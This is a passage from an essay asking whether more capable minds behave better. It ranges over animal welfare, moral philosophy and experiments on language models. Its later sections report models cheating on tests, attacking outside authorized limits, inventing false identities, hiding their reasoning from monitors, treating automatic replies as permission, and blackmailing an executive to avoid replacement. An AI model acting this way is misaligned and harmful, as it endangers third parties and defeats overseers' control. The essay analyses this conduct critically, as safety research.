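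The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimated in 2019 that about three quarters of the world's farmed land animals lived on factory farms, as did 99 per cent of those in the United States. Chickens raised for meat live for about six weeks, and selective breeding makes them grow so fast that many struggle to walk. A caged hen may have less floor space than a sheet of typing paper. Farmers raise chickens this way because it is the cheapest way to produce meat and eggs, not out of hatred. Greater knowledge has made the treatment of these animals worse, because advances in genetics, nutrition, medicine and ventilation made it possible to keep thousands of birds indoors.

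Over the same two centuries, laws gave animals more protection. In 1822 Britain made it a crime to treat cattle and horses cruelly. It banned bear-baiting and cockfighting in 1835 and regulated experiments on animals in 1876. After Ruth Harrison described factory farming in her book *Animal Machines* (1964), a British government committee recommended that farm animals should at least have room to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom themselves and stretch their limbs. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012.

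These laws usually protect animals least where cruelty is most profitable. The American law on humane slaughter, passed in 1958, does not cover poultry, and the Animal Welfare Act of 1966 leaves out animals raised for food. In 2021 the European Commission promised that by the end of 2023 it would propose a ban on all cages, but it missed the deadline. Whales have fared better. Most whaling countries agreed in the 1980s to stop hunting them commercially, partly because people had come to admire their intelligence. By then, whalers had killed nearly three million whales that century, and whaling made little money.

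### Whether clever or educated people treat animals better

Catharine Gale and colleagues followed 8,170 British people who had taken IQ tests at the age of ten. By thirty, 4.5 per cent called themselves vegetarian. The odds of doing so were 38 per cent higher for every 15 points of childhood IQ, or 20 per cent higher after the researchers adjusted for sex, social class and qualifications. A third of these vegetarians said they ate fish or chicken.

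The link between intelligence and vegetarianism is real but weak. If people of average IQ had a 4.5 per cent chance of being vegetarian, the study's unadjusted odds imply about 8 per cent at an IQ of 130, so more than nine in ten people with that IQ would still eat meat. The study did not establish whether the vegetarians were concerned about animals or health. Comparing the United States with India gives the opposite impression, because the average American eats more than ten times as much meat as the average Indian and has had several more years of schooling. Income and religion explain much of that gap, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing either pattern to education.

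Moral philosophers are a test case for whether reasoning makes people kinder to animals. Their training seems to have changed their opinions about eating meat much more than their diets. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and reported in 2014 that 60 per cent of ethicists thought it was wrong to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that was not statistically significant.

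Students responded better in an experiment by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and the philosopher Peter Singer (2020). The researchers randomly assigned classes to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then examined what the students bought on campus. The share of meals containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed eating meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. This is some of the best evidence that moral argument can improve behaviour towards those who can't retaliate. However, the experiment tested the effect of exposure to an argument rather than the effect of intelligence, because random assignment left the two groups about equally intelligent.

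Intelligent people can also use their reasoning to excuse themselves. In a 2016 study by Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan, telling people that an animal was highly intelligent raised their concern for a tapir or an imaginary alien creature much more than for a pig.

### The other human species

A hundred thousand years ago, several human species were alive. The Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after *Homo sapiens* spread through Europe. The Denisovans of Asia and the very small people of Flores island also died out. Peter cited the Neanderthals in arguing against Hall, asking whether trading with us would have saved them.

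It is unclear how much our ancestors contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. One Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a rib wound that may have come from a light throwing spear, a weapon that researchers associate with *Homo sapiens*. This is almost the only physical evidence of violence between the two species. Our ancestors could also have caused most of the decline without fighting, by hunting the same animals more efficiently or bringing new diseases. In simulations by Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019), inbreeding, trouble finding mates and bad luck were enough to wipe out small Neanderthal populations within 10,000 years, even with no competitors. The two species also interbred, and most people outside Africa get 1 or 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

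Nobody has shown that Neanderthals were less intelligent than *Homo sapiens*, and their brains were as large as ours. Their disappearance is therefore weak evidence about how a more intelligent species treats a less intelligent one, although it shows that being closely related to *Homo sapiens* did not guarantee survival.

### Singer's expanding circle

Singer offers a reason to hope that intelligence will eventually benefit the weak. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he argues that people first cared only about their family and tribe, then their nation and later all humanity, and that consistency requires them to include animals too. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, call him the most influential living philosopher to measure moral progress solely by whether a change widens this circle.

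Singer thinks reasoning has done much to widen people's moral concern. Pinker took the image of an escalator of reason from Singer, and both argue that people who justify their actions to others have to give reasons that apply to everyone. Singer extends this argument to every creature that can suffer. If the argument works, it should apply to any reasoner that cares about justifying its actions, including one so powerful that nobody could punish it.

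The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, objects that this history leaves out those who have lost moral standing. In Herodotus, the god Pan complains to a messenger that the messenger's city neglects him, and the city believes the report and makes amends. Today even believers let developers build on sacred ground. Gwern also lists fetuses, prisoners, the graves of ancestors, and snakes, which many peoples once held sacred. With these losses counted, the circle of moral concern may have changed its members rather than grown.

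A defender of Singer can reply that ignoring Pan harms nobody if Pan doesn't exist. Gwern expects this reply and quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that we stopped executing witches because we stopped believing in them, which is an advance in knowledge rather than in morality. A defender who says that changes of belief don't narrow the moral circle must also accept that they don't widen it. Singer can then leave out the gods, but Pinker and others can no longer cite the end of witch-hunting as moral progress.

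Some of Gwern's other examples are weak. Medieval courts tried rats and insects, and sometimes acquitted them, but they also hanged pigs. Sacred status did not always protect animals. The ancient Egyptians bred and killed ibises by the million to mummify them as offerings to the god Thoth.

Factory farming is a stronger example because nobody disputes that the animals exist. Singer would agree that it is an atrocity, and he attacked it in *Animal Liberation* in 1975. He can say that the expanding circle shows where consistent reasoning ought to lead, and that people have so far failed to follow it. That is a fair defence of his ethics, but the argument from human evidence needs a prediction about what intelligent beings will do, and humans mostly haven't done what Singer's reasoning requires.

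Gwern also suggests that some apparent progress results from safety. The United States has not executed a traitor for decades, possibly because no traitor could now bring about its conquest. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whom Sauer and colleagues discuss, are more hopeful than Gwern. They think people can extend moral concern to strangers and even animals, but only in favourable conditions, such as those in some modern societies. If they are right, a society could extend its moral concern and later withdraw it without anyone's intelligence changing.

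### Bargaining with someone stronger

Animal farming is closer to the relation between a superintelligence and humans than relations among people are, because one side is far more intelligent and has nearly all the power. It shows that even if greater intelligence makes people treat each other better, as step 4 of the argument says, the effect need not extend to other species. Most people dislike cruelty to animals, but they still pay for it when the animals are out of sight and the meat is cheap.

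Human treatment of animals is also only one case. Humans evolved to eat meat, and a mind with no appetite for it would have no reason to build a chicken farm. But people have also harmed many wild animals they did not want to eat, by turning forests into fields. Being useful does not guarantee safety either. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors did the same work more cheaply. Human work could lose its value in the same way, which casts doubt on Hall's expectation that more productive AIs would keep trading with us.

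The biggest difference is that people can argue and make agreements. A hen can't promise a farmer anything or testify about her cage. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789 and helped turn British readers against the slave trade. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by fighting for it, then founded a state that other countries had to deal with.

However, arguments and agreements have not always protected people from a stronger party. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them when settlers wanted the land. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory. Six years later the army drove most of the Cherokee out, and thousands died.

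## Whether more capable language models behave better

The evidence on people and animals applies to machines only by analogy, but researchers can test language models directly. If greater intelligence improved conduct in any mind, as step 5 of the argument requires, more capable models should cooperate more readily, stay within the limits people set and do less harm.

To test whether ability improves behavior, researchers need models that differ only in ability, and these are hard to find. When a developer releases a new version, it has usually also changed the training data and the way it teaches the model to behave, so a change in conduct could come from either. Models from rival developers differ in even more ways. Researchers come closest to varying ability alone when they test one model with and without reasoning, meaning writing out intermediate steps before answering. Reasoning usually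 makes a model much better at mathematics and programming.

### Games with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) made this comparison with games that economists use in experiments with people. In its public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them into a common fund. The fund works as in Rand's experiments, so a player who contributes gets back only half of those points.

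Li and Shirado tested a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and changed only its reasoning. When it answered at once, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps first, its rate of cooperation fell by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps it contributed in a third of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, again with 100 trials each. In each cell, the first number is for the ordinary model and the second is for the reasoning model.

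| Models | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game | Points given away in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41, 32 |

The reasoning models were less generous in every game, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only entry in the table that is clearly a single model with a reasoning mode users can switch on, and it still cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time with that mode on. The drop from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1 was much larger, but o1 came out seven months later and had extra training in solving problems, and that training may explain part of the drop.

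The drop is also hard to interpret. The instructions called the task a game, counted points and did not give the model a goal. In one trial, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with ensuring its self-interest, which the instructions had not asked for. A model trained on many economics textbooks may treat defecting as the correct answer. But the reasoning models did not simply maximize their points. In the dictator game, where giving earns nothing, o1 gave away an average of 42 out of 100 points.

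Li and Shirado had groups of four models play a public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. More intelligent people had done the opposite in repeated games, sustaining cooperation where others let it collapse. However, the researchers didn't tell the models how many rounds they would play, only that future interactions were uncertain.

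### Models that could punish free-riders

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. If all seven shared one fund, each token a copy contributed returned 0.23 tokens to that copy and 1.37 to the other six combined. Before each round, each copy chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

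The ordinary models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B), and none free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing five tokens or fewer. People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3. Of the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and free-rode 69 per cent of the time, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 and free-rode 51 per cent of the time.

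One of the reasoning models, o3-mini, has adjustable reasoning effort, and its results don't fit the paper's title. Its contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Comparing these settings comes closer to varying ability alone than comparing o1-mini with Llama does. The larger contributions did not make the group better off. At high effort, 30 per cent of choices were free-riding, and players earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The high setting and o1-preview had only one run each, so chance may explain much of this.

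Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't naturally bring cooperation, which may need targeted training. Their data support this conclusion better than the stronger claim that reasoning corrupts models.

### Newer models

The models in both studies are now old. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, some released in early 2026, from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or whether it could reason.

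Some of these results support the argument from human evidence. Google's small Gemini Flash models cooperated more with each generation, rising from 8 to 57 per cent of the time. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and its larger models about 70 per cent. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, falling from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Switching reasoning on or off made almost no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it, and the two rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point.

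The gap between small and large Claude models may have more to do with their opponents than with ability. Affonso had the smaller models play each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, but the larger ones played only the fixed strategies. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. If a partner cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, a model with those habits will cooperate in roughly

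0.928*x* + 0.045(1 − *x*)

of them. That comes to 71 per cent if *x* is three quarters and 40 per cent if *x* is two fifths. Those are almost exactly the rates of the large and small Claude models, so a tougher set of opponents could produce the whole gap. The rise among the Gemini Flash models can't be explained this way, because they all faced the same opponents.

Affonso's games also had a known last round, in which a player can defect without punishment. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round, but in none of them in the tenth. This is strategic cooperation, like that of the more intelligent students, and it doesn't protect a partner once the future no longer matters. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the last round, whereas people usually do so 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's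 training has led these models to value cooperation for its own sake, but admits that they may just not take into account that defection in the last round goes unpunished.

### The same model in different games

Cooperation rates vary so much between experiments that they are hard to treat as a measure of character. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. It cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), but Affonso found that it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 22 per cent after its partner defected. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in three of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas, but never free-rode when it played with copies of itself.

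*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number changed how often models cooperated, even though it leaves the best strategy unchanged. The effect depended on the model and the language of the instructions. A person who cared about their partner would not stop caring because the experimenter switched from dollars to cents.

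*The Memory Curse* includes one comparison between models that differ mainly in size. OpenAI released the open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B together, and their names give their approximate size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. With reasoning off, both models nearly always cooperated when they were shown only one previous round. When they were shown 80, the small model cooperated 25 per cent of the time and the large one 100 per cent. This result favours the larger model, but two models are too few to establish that cooperation increases with size.

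### Simulated nuclear crises

How a model behaves when only a few points are at stake may not show how it would behave in a serious conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

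Over 21 games, Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately started an all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. No model used any of the eight available ways to make concessions, even when it was losing.

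GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently under a deadline, using nuclear weapons in every game that had one and in 17 per cent of games that didn't. Someone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have thought it unusually restrained.

The models could describe the danger. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and that its intellectual approach could make it overconfident, but in the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The models also deceived skillfully. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, which built trust, and then went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved.

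Payne did not compare weaker models with stronger ones, so his results can't show whether ability makes models more aggressive. The models were also playing national leaders in a game they could win or lose, so aggressive play doesn't establish that the models themselves are aggressive. The games do show that insight and foresight don't guarantee restraint in this setting. They also show that a developer's models may not be as cooperative in one task as in another, since Anthropic's larger models were the most cooperative in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas.

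### Requests for help with crime

Outside games, reasoning models have sometimes behaved better than ordinary ones. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for safety. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which lack built-in reasoning, put up little resistance to requests for help planning terrorist attacks or designing biological weapons.

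GPT-4o nearly always cooperated in Li and Shirado's games, but it also cooperated with people who said they wanted to hurt others. It might have done both because it tends to go along with whatever people seem to want. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and o3 may have had better training of this kind, so reasoning may not be what made it safer.

### Staying within the rules

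By 2026, developers were giving models computers and long tasks, and evaluators could watch whether they followed instructions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would cheat on security puzzles that they had to solve by a permitted route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models. Among three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the others had about as many, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The OpenAI models became more capable with each version without becoming clearly more or less honest.

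Another AISI test in 2026 went more seriously wrong. The institute ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Those counts can't be compared fairly without knowing how many of the 122 runs each model had.

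AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in a simulation. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for on software outside the limits of the test. The programs that normally block such behaviour were switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer. AISI considers the main limitation of the test to be that Astra may have detected signs of the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

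On its face, this is a case of three successive models behaving worse as they became more capable. But a model completes an attack only if it tries and succeeds, so the rate is

*a* × *s*,

where *a* is the share of runs in which the model tries and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. If Sol and Astra had both tried in 35 per cent of runs, a success rate of 18 per cent for Sol and 83 per cent for Astra would have produced the published figures. A gap in skill that large is possible. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes an AISI exercise that Astra finished in all 11 uninterrupted runs and Sol never finished.

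Skill probably explains only part of the difference. AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unauthorized attack activity more often than the earlier models, including inventing false identities to deceive developers. Some of these steps need persistence more than technical skill. Astra therefore seems to have been more willing than Sol to break the rules in this simulation, though the difference in willingness is probably smaller than the ratio of 29.2 to 6.3.

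### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about the same two models. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra, calls Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized limits. OpenAI had run both models on more than 54,000 tasks like those its staff give to its coding system. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. That difference is too large to be chance.

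OpenAI also built a test based on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond the permitted target in this test, while Sol, with its safeguards off, went beyond it in 48 per cent of cases.

These results and AISI's can both be right. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident when it was finishing Astra, so it could train the model to avoid similar behaviour. AISI's simulation presented a different temptation, and a model that has learned not to repeat one mistake may still make another. If this is the explanation, Astra's good results reflect training on familiar situations, while its bad results show how greater ability affects behaviour in situations the training did not cover. But nobody has tested this directly, and the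 two simulations differed in many other ways.

A developer's count of flags also depends on what its monitors can detect. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. The company says its evidence of evasion comes largely from such tests, and it saw no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text. These findings are therefore not enough to dismiss the lower count, but a model that got better at concealment without behaving better would also receive fewer flags.

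The next version seems to have behaved worse. Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to worries that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. A new version can therefore misbehave enough for its developer to hold it back, even if the previous version tested better than the one before.

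A risk rating also differs from a measure of conduct. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and in the same document called it better aligned than Sol. As with clever criminals, a model that misbehaves less often can still do more harm in total if each case does more damage.

### Ethics tests and capability

Alan Thompson based his case for benevolent machines on GPT-4's high score on a test of moral reasoning. More capable models tend to score higher on such tests. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues examined this pattern in dozens of models. They combined each model's results on general tests, such as mathematics and reading comprehension, into a single capability score, then checked how closely that score correlated with results on tests that were supposed to measure safety.

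Scores on ETHICS, a test that asks whether people in short stories have done something clearly wrong, correlated strongly with models' general ability. Ren and colleagues thought this was a reason to be suspicious of the test. A model can do well by understanding the story and predicting what most people would say, and greater general ability helps with both. Developers could therefore report progress on ethics when they had only made a more capable model. The correlation did not hold in the same way for MACHIAVELLI, a test that records how often a model deceives or harms characters while playing text adventures.

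Later work has made even the link with moral reasoning less certain. In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released MoReBench, a test that scores models on their reasoning about moral problems, not only on their final answers. Experts listed what a good answer should consider or avoid in each of 1,000 situations. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it did on the test.

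### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

Behaving well during a task is harder for a model than answering a moral question. The person who wrote the question has already picked out what matters, and a good answer doesn't conflict with any other goal. During a task, the model has to detect that a moral question has come up, and the honest choice may mean failing at the task.

In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models managing email at a fictional company discovered that an executive was about to replace them and found evidence that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs of one version of the test. Some of the models wrote that blackmail was unethical before going ahead, so a higher score on ETHICS would not have prevented it. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and those models are now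 more than a year old.

Astra's behaviour in the AISI simulation is a more recent example. Unlike Sol and GPT-5.5, which never asked for permission, Astra often asked before it attacked. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. According to Punto Informatico, it also claimed that the attack was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it. Astra seems to have understood better than the older models that it needed permission, yet it attacked more often than they did.

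Models can also recognise that a request is dishonest and carry it out because a user wants it. Affonso cites experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which people asked either a language model or another person to cheat for them. The models complied 79 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the people asked, even though the models could have explained why cheating is wrong at least as well as most of those people.

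Greater moral knowledge may still improve the conduct of a well-trained model. A model trained to be fair can act fairly in an unfamiliar case only if it can work out what fairness requires there, and a more capable model will usually be better at this. But the same understanding of what people consider acceptable would help a badly trained model find excuses they might accept.

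## Whether the human findings apply to artificial minds

Researchers have tested language models that people can still monitor, correct and withdraw. The argument from human evidence is about machines far more intelligent than any person, and nobody can test those because none exists. Anyone who uses the human findings to predict how such machines would behave has to show that whatever makes intelligent people behave better would also work in a machine.

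### What each effect depends on

The table lists the main cases, the most likely mechanism in each, and what an agent needs for that mechanism to affect it. The mechanisms are partly guesswork, because most of the studies measured behaviour, not its causes.

| Case | What varied | Likely mechanism | What the agent needs | Would an AI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide in Europe | Courts and trade | Violence cost more and peace paid better | Others who can punish it and have something it wants | Only while people can catch and stop it |
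| Attitudes since 1900 | Schooling and abstract reasoning | People applied general rules to strangers | A wish to be fair, or to look consistent | It can reason, but the wish depends on its training |
| Swedish brothers | Test scores | Foresight and self-control | Impulses it would regret, and a fear of punishment | Foresight, but perhaps not the rest |
| School-leaving laws | Time at school | Supervision at the riskiest age | Supervisors, and temptations that fade with age | Supervisors at first, but its temptations need not fade |
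| Repeated games | Matrix scores | Consistent pursuit of long-term gain | A partner who can retaliate | With other AIs, probably; with people, only for a time |
| Truck drivers' repayments | IQ | Fairness, or a habit of reciprocity | Social emotions or long experience of being repaid | Possibly, if training produces something similar |
| Students' meals | Exposure to an argument | Sympathy for animals | Some concern for the victims | It depends on its training |
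| Bonobos and tame foxes | Selection for tolerance | Gentler animals left more offspring | Someone who selects for gentleness | Yes, while developers choose which models to keep |

Punishment and supervision explain much of what the table shows. They can restrain an AI as long as people can catch and stop it, but that becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable. They therefore can't support the prediction that smarter machines will be kinder.

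Sympathy and fairness would not weaken in this way. But no study in the table made agents who cared nothing for others start caring by making them more intelligent. The students who ate less meat had presumably felt some sympathy for animals before the class. The foxes are the most encouraging case for AI, but their breeders selected them for tameness without considering intelligence.

### Moving a finding from one population to another

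There is a mathematical theory of when a causal finding about one population applies to another. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this transportability. In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment on each age group. They want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age would respond in the same way in both cities, the answer is

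*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*),

where the sum runs over every age group *z*. The expression do(*x*) means that researchers impose the treatment *x* instead of watching who chooses it, *y* is the outcome, and the asterisk marks the new population. You take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York.

Here is an invented example closer to the present subject. A trial in one city finds that a course in reasoning cuts the share of impulsive teenagers who later commit an assault from 20 per cent to 12, and the share of calm teenagers who do so from 4 per cent to 3. Half the city's teenagers are impulsive, so the course lowers the overall rate from 12 per cent to 7.5. In a second city only a fifth are impulsive. The rate there with the course should be

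(0.2 × 12) + (0.8 × 3) = 4.8 per cent,

compared with 7.2 per cent without it. The course still helps, but by 2.4 percentage points instead of 4.5.

Suppose that a third city also contains intelligent machines. The formula requires their assault rate after the course, but the trial included no machines, so it provides no estimate of that rate. If machines make up a tenth of the third city and the other residents are like those of the second, the overall rate could be anything from 4.3 to 14.3 per cent. If the whole population consists of machines, it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and testing more teenagers would not narrow that range.

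Findings about calm, patient people may not apply to a calm, patient machine, because a trait can predict an effect in one population only because of what accompanies it there. Pearl and Bareinboim's second example shows how this happens. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers had recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. Language skill doesn't affect how anyone responds to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills when they are younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills will usually differ in age, and may respond differently. Similarly, calmness in a teenager may go with a secure childhood and a working conscience, but a machine may be calm simply because it was built without a temper, even if it has no conscience.

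To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and mark each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. To leave out a marker is to assume that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a marker, nothing learned in the first population can be applied to the second. For AI, the disputed mechanism is how intelligence affects conduct, so the marker belongs on conduct, which is the outcome, and reweighting the human findings by other traits cannot correct for this possible difference.

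None of this is evidence that machines will behave badly. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". The differences between people and machines are threats of this kind, and listing them doesn't prove that any of them matters. Rats and people differ in many ways, yet many poisons kill both. But someone who predicts benevolence from the human data has to state which mechanism is the same in machines and give a reason for believing it.

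Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three ways populations can differ. They may have different amounts of some trait, the trait may have a different effect in each, or a causal link that exists in one may be missing from the other. Reweighting corrects only for the first difference. Khosrowi imagines extra lessons that help pupils in one school system but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs help. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take the lessons would make the prediction worse.

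He writes the effect of one more unit of a cause as *b* + *gW*, where *W* is a trait that changes the effect and *b* and *g* are fixed numbers. Let the cause be ability, the outcome be how well an agent treats others, and *W* be its concern for them, from 0 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is −1 and *g* is 2. More ability then improves the conduct of someone whose concern is 0.8 (the effect is +0.6) and worsens the conduct of someone who has none (−1). Researchers studying mostly decent people would correctly find that ability improves their conduct, but that finding would not apply to an indifferent machine. The researchers could look at the few indifferent people in the data instead, but they would still have to assume that *b* and *g* are the same for machines.

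### The extrapolator's circle

Checking that assumption is difficult. In his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel called the problem the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate from one population to another because they can't study the second directly. But to know that the two are alike enough, they seem to need the knowledge about the second that they lack. Khosrowi illustrates the problem with a population in which *X* causes *Z* and *Z* causes *Y*. If you confirm both links in the second population, you have already learned that *X* causes *Y* there, so the evidence from the first adds nothing.

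In AI, intelligence might lead to foresight, and foresight to less harm. The first step is easy to accept, because a superintelligence would surely foresee consequences. To confirm the second, we would need to know whether a superintelligence that foresees harm does less of it, and if we knew that, we would not need statistics about Swedish conscripts to answer the question.

One way to ignore the extrapolator's circle is to assume that the populations are alike until somebody finds a relevant difference. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least. We know very little about superintelligence, so the assumption would make the inference from humans very easy to justify.

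Steel thought scientists could sometimes escape the circle by comparing only the stages of a process where a difference is likely. His example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, which cause cancer in rats but did not seem to do so in mice. Researchers could not ethically test them on people, so they compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the rats. The researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide without tracing the whole process in humans.

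The equivalent stage for AI comes between foreseeing that an action will hurt somebody and deciding whether to take it. At that stage, people may feel pity, shame or fear. Researchers could look for something that serves the same function in today's language models and test whether it persists as the models become more capable. This research would be sensible, but its evidence would come from existing AI systems instead of humans.

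Khosrowi also doubts that Steel's method works well for predictions. In Steel's example, people had already eaten contaminated food and developed liver cancer at high rates. To find out whether the poison or hepatitis B was to blame, scientists could examine the late stages of that process. With superintelligence, neither the cause nor the effect has occurred yet.

### The mental equipment that humans share

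Yudkowsky had made a less formal version of this objection in 2008. He argued that humans must be alike in most of their mental equipment because of how evolution builds complicated organs. Suppose an organ works only if ten genes are present, and half the population has each gene, independently of the others. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so the organ would help almost nobody and natural selection could not favour it. Selection can build such an organ gradually if each new gene works with others that nearly everyone already has. This is why robins can differ in how smooth their feathers are but all have wings.

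Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of emotions. In every known culture people feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. Psychologists dispute his further claim that everyone expresses them with the same faces, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

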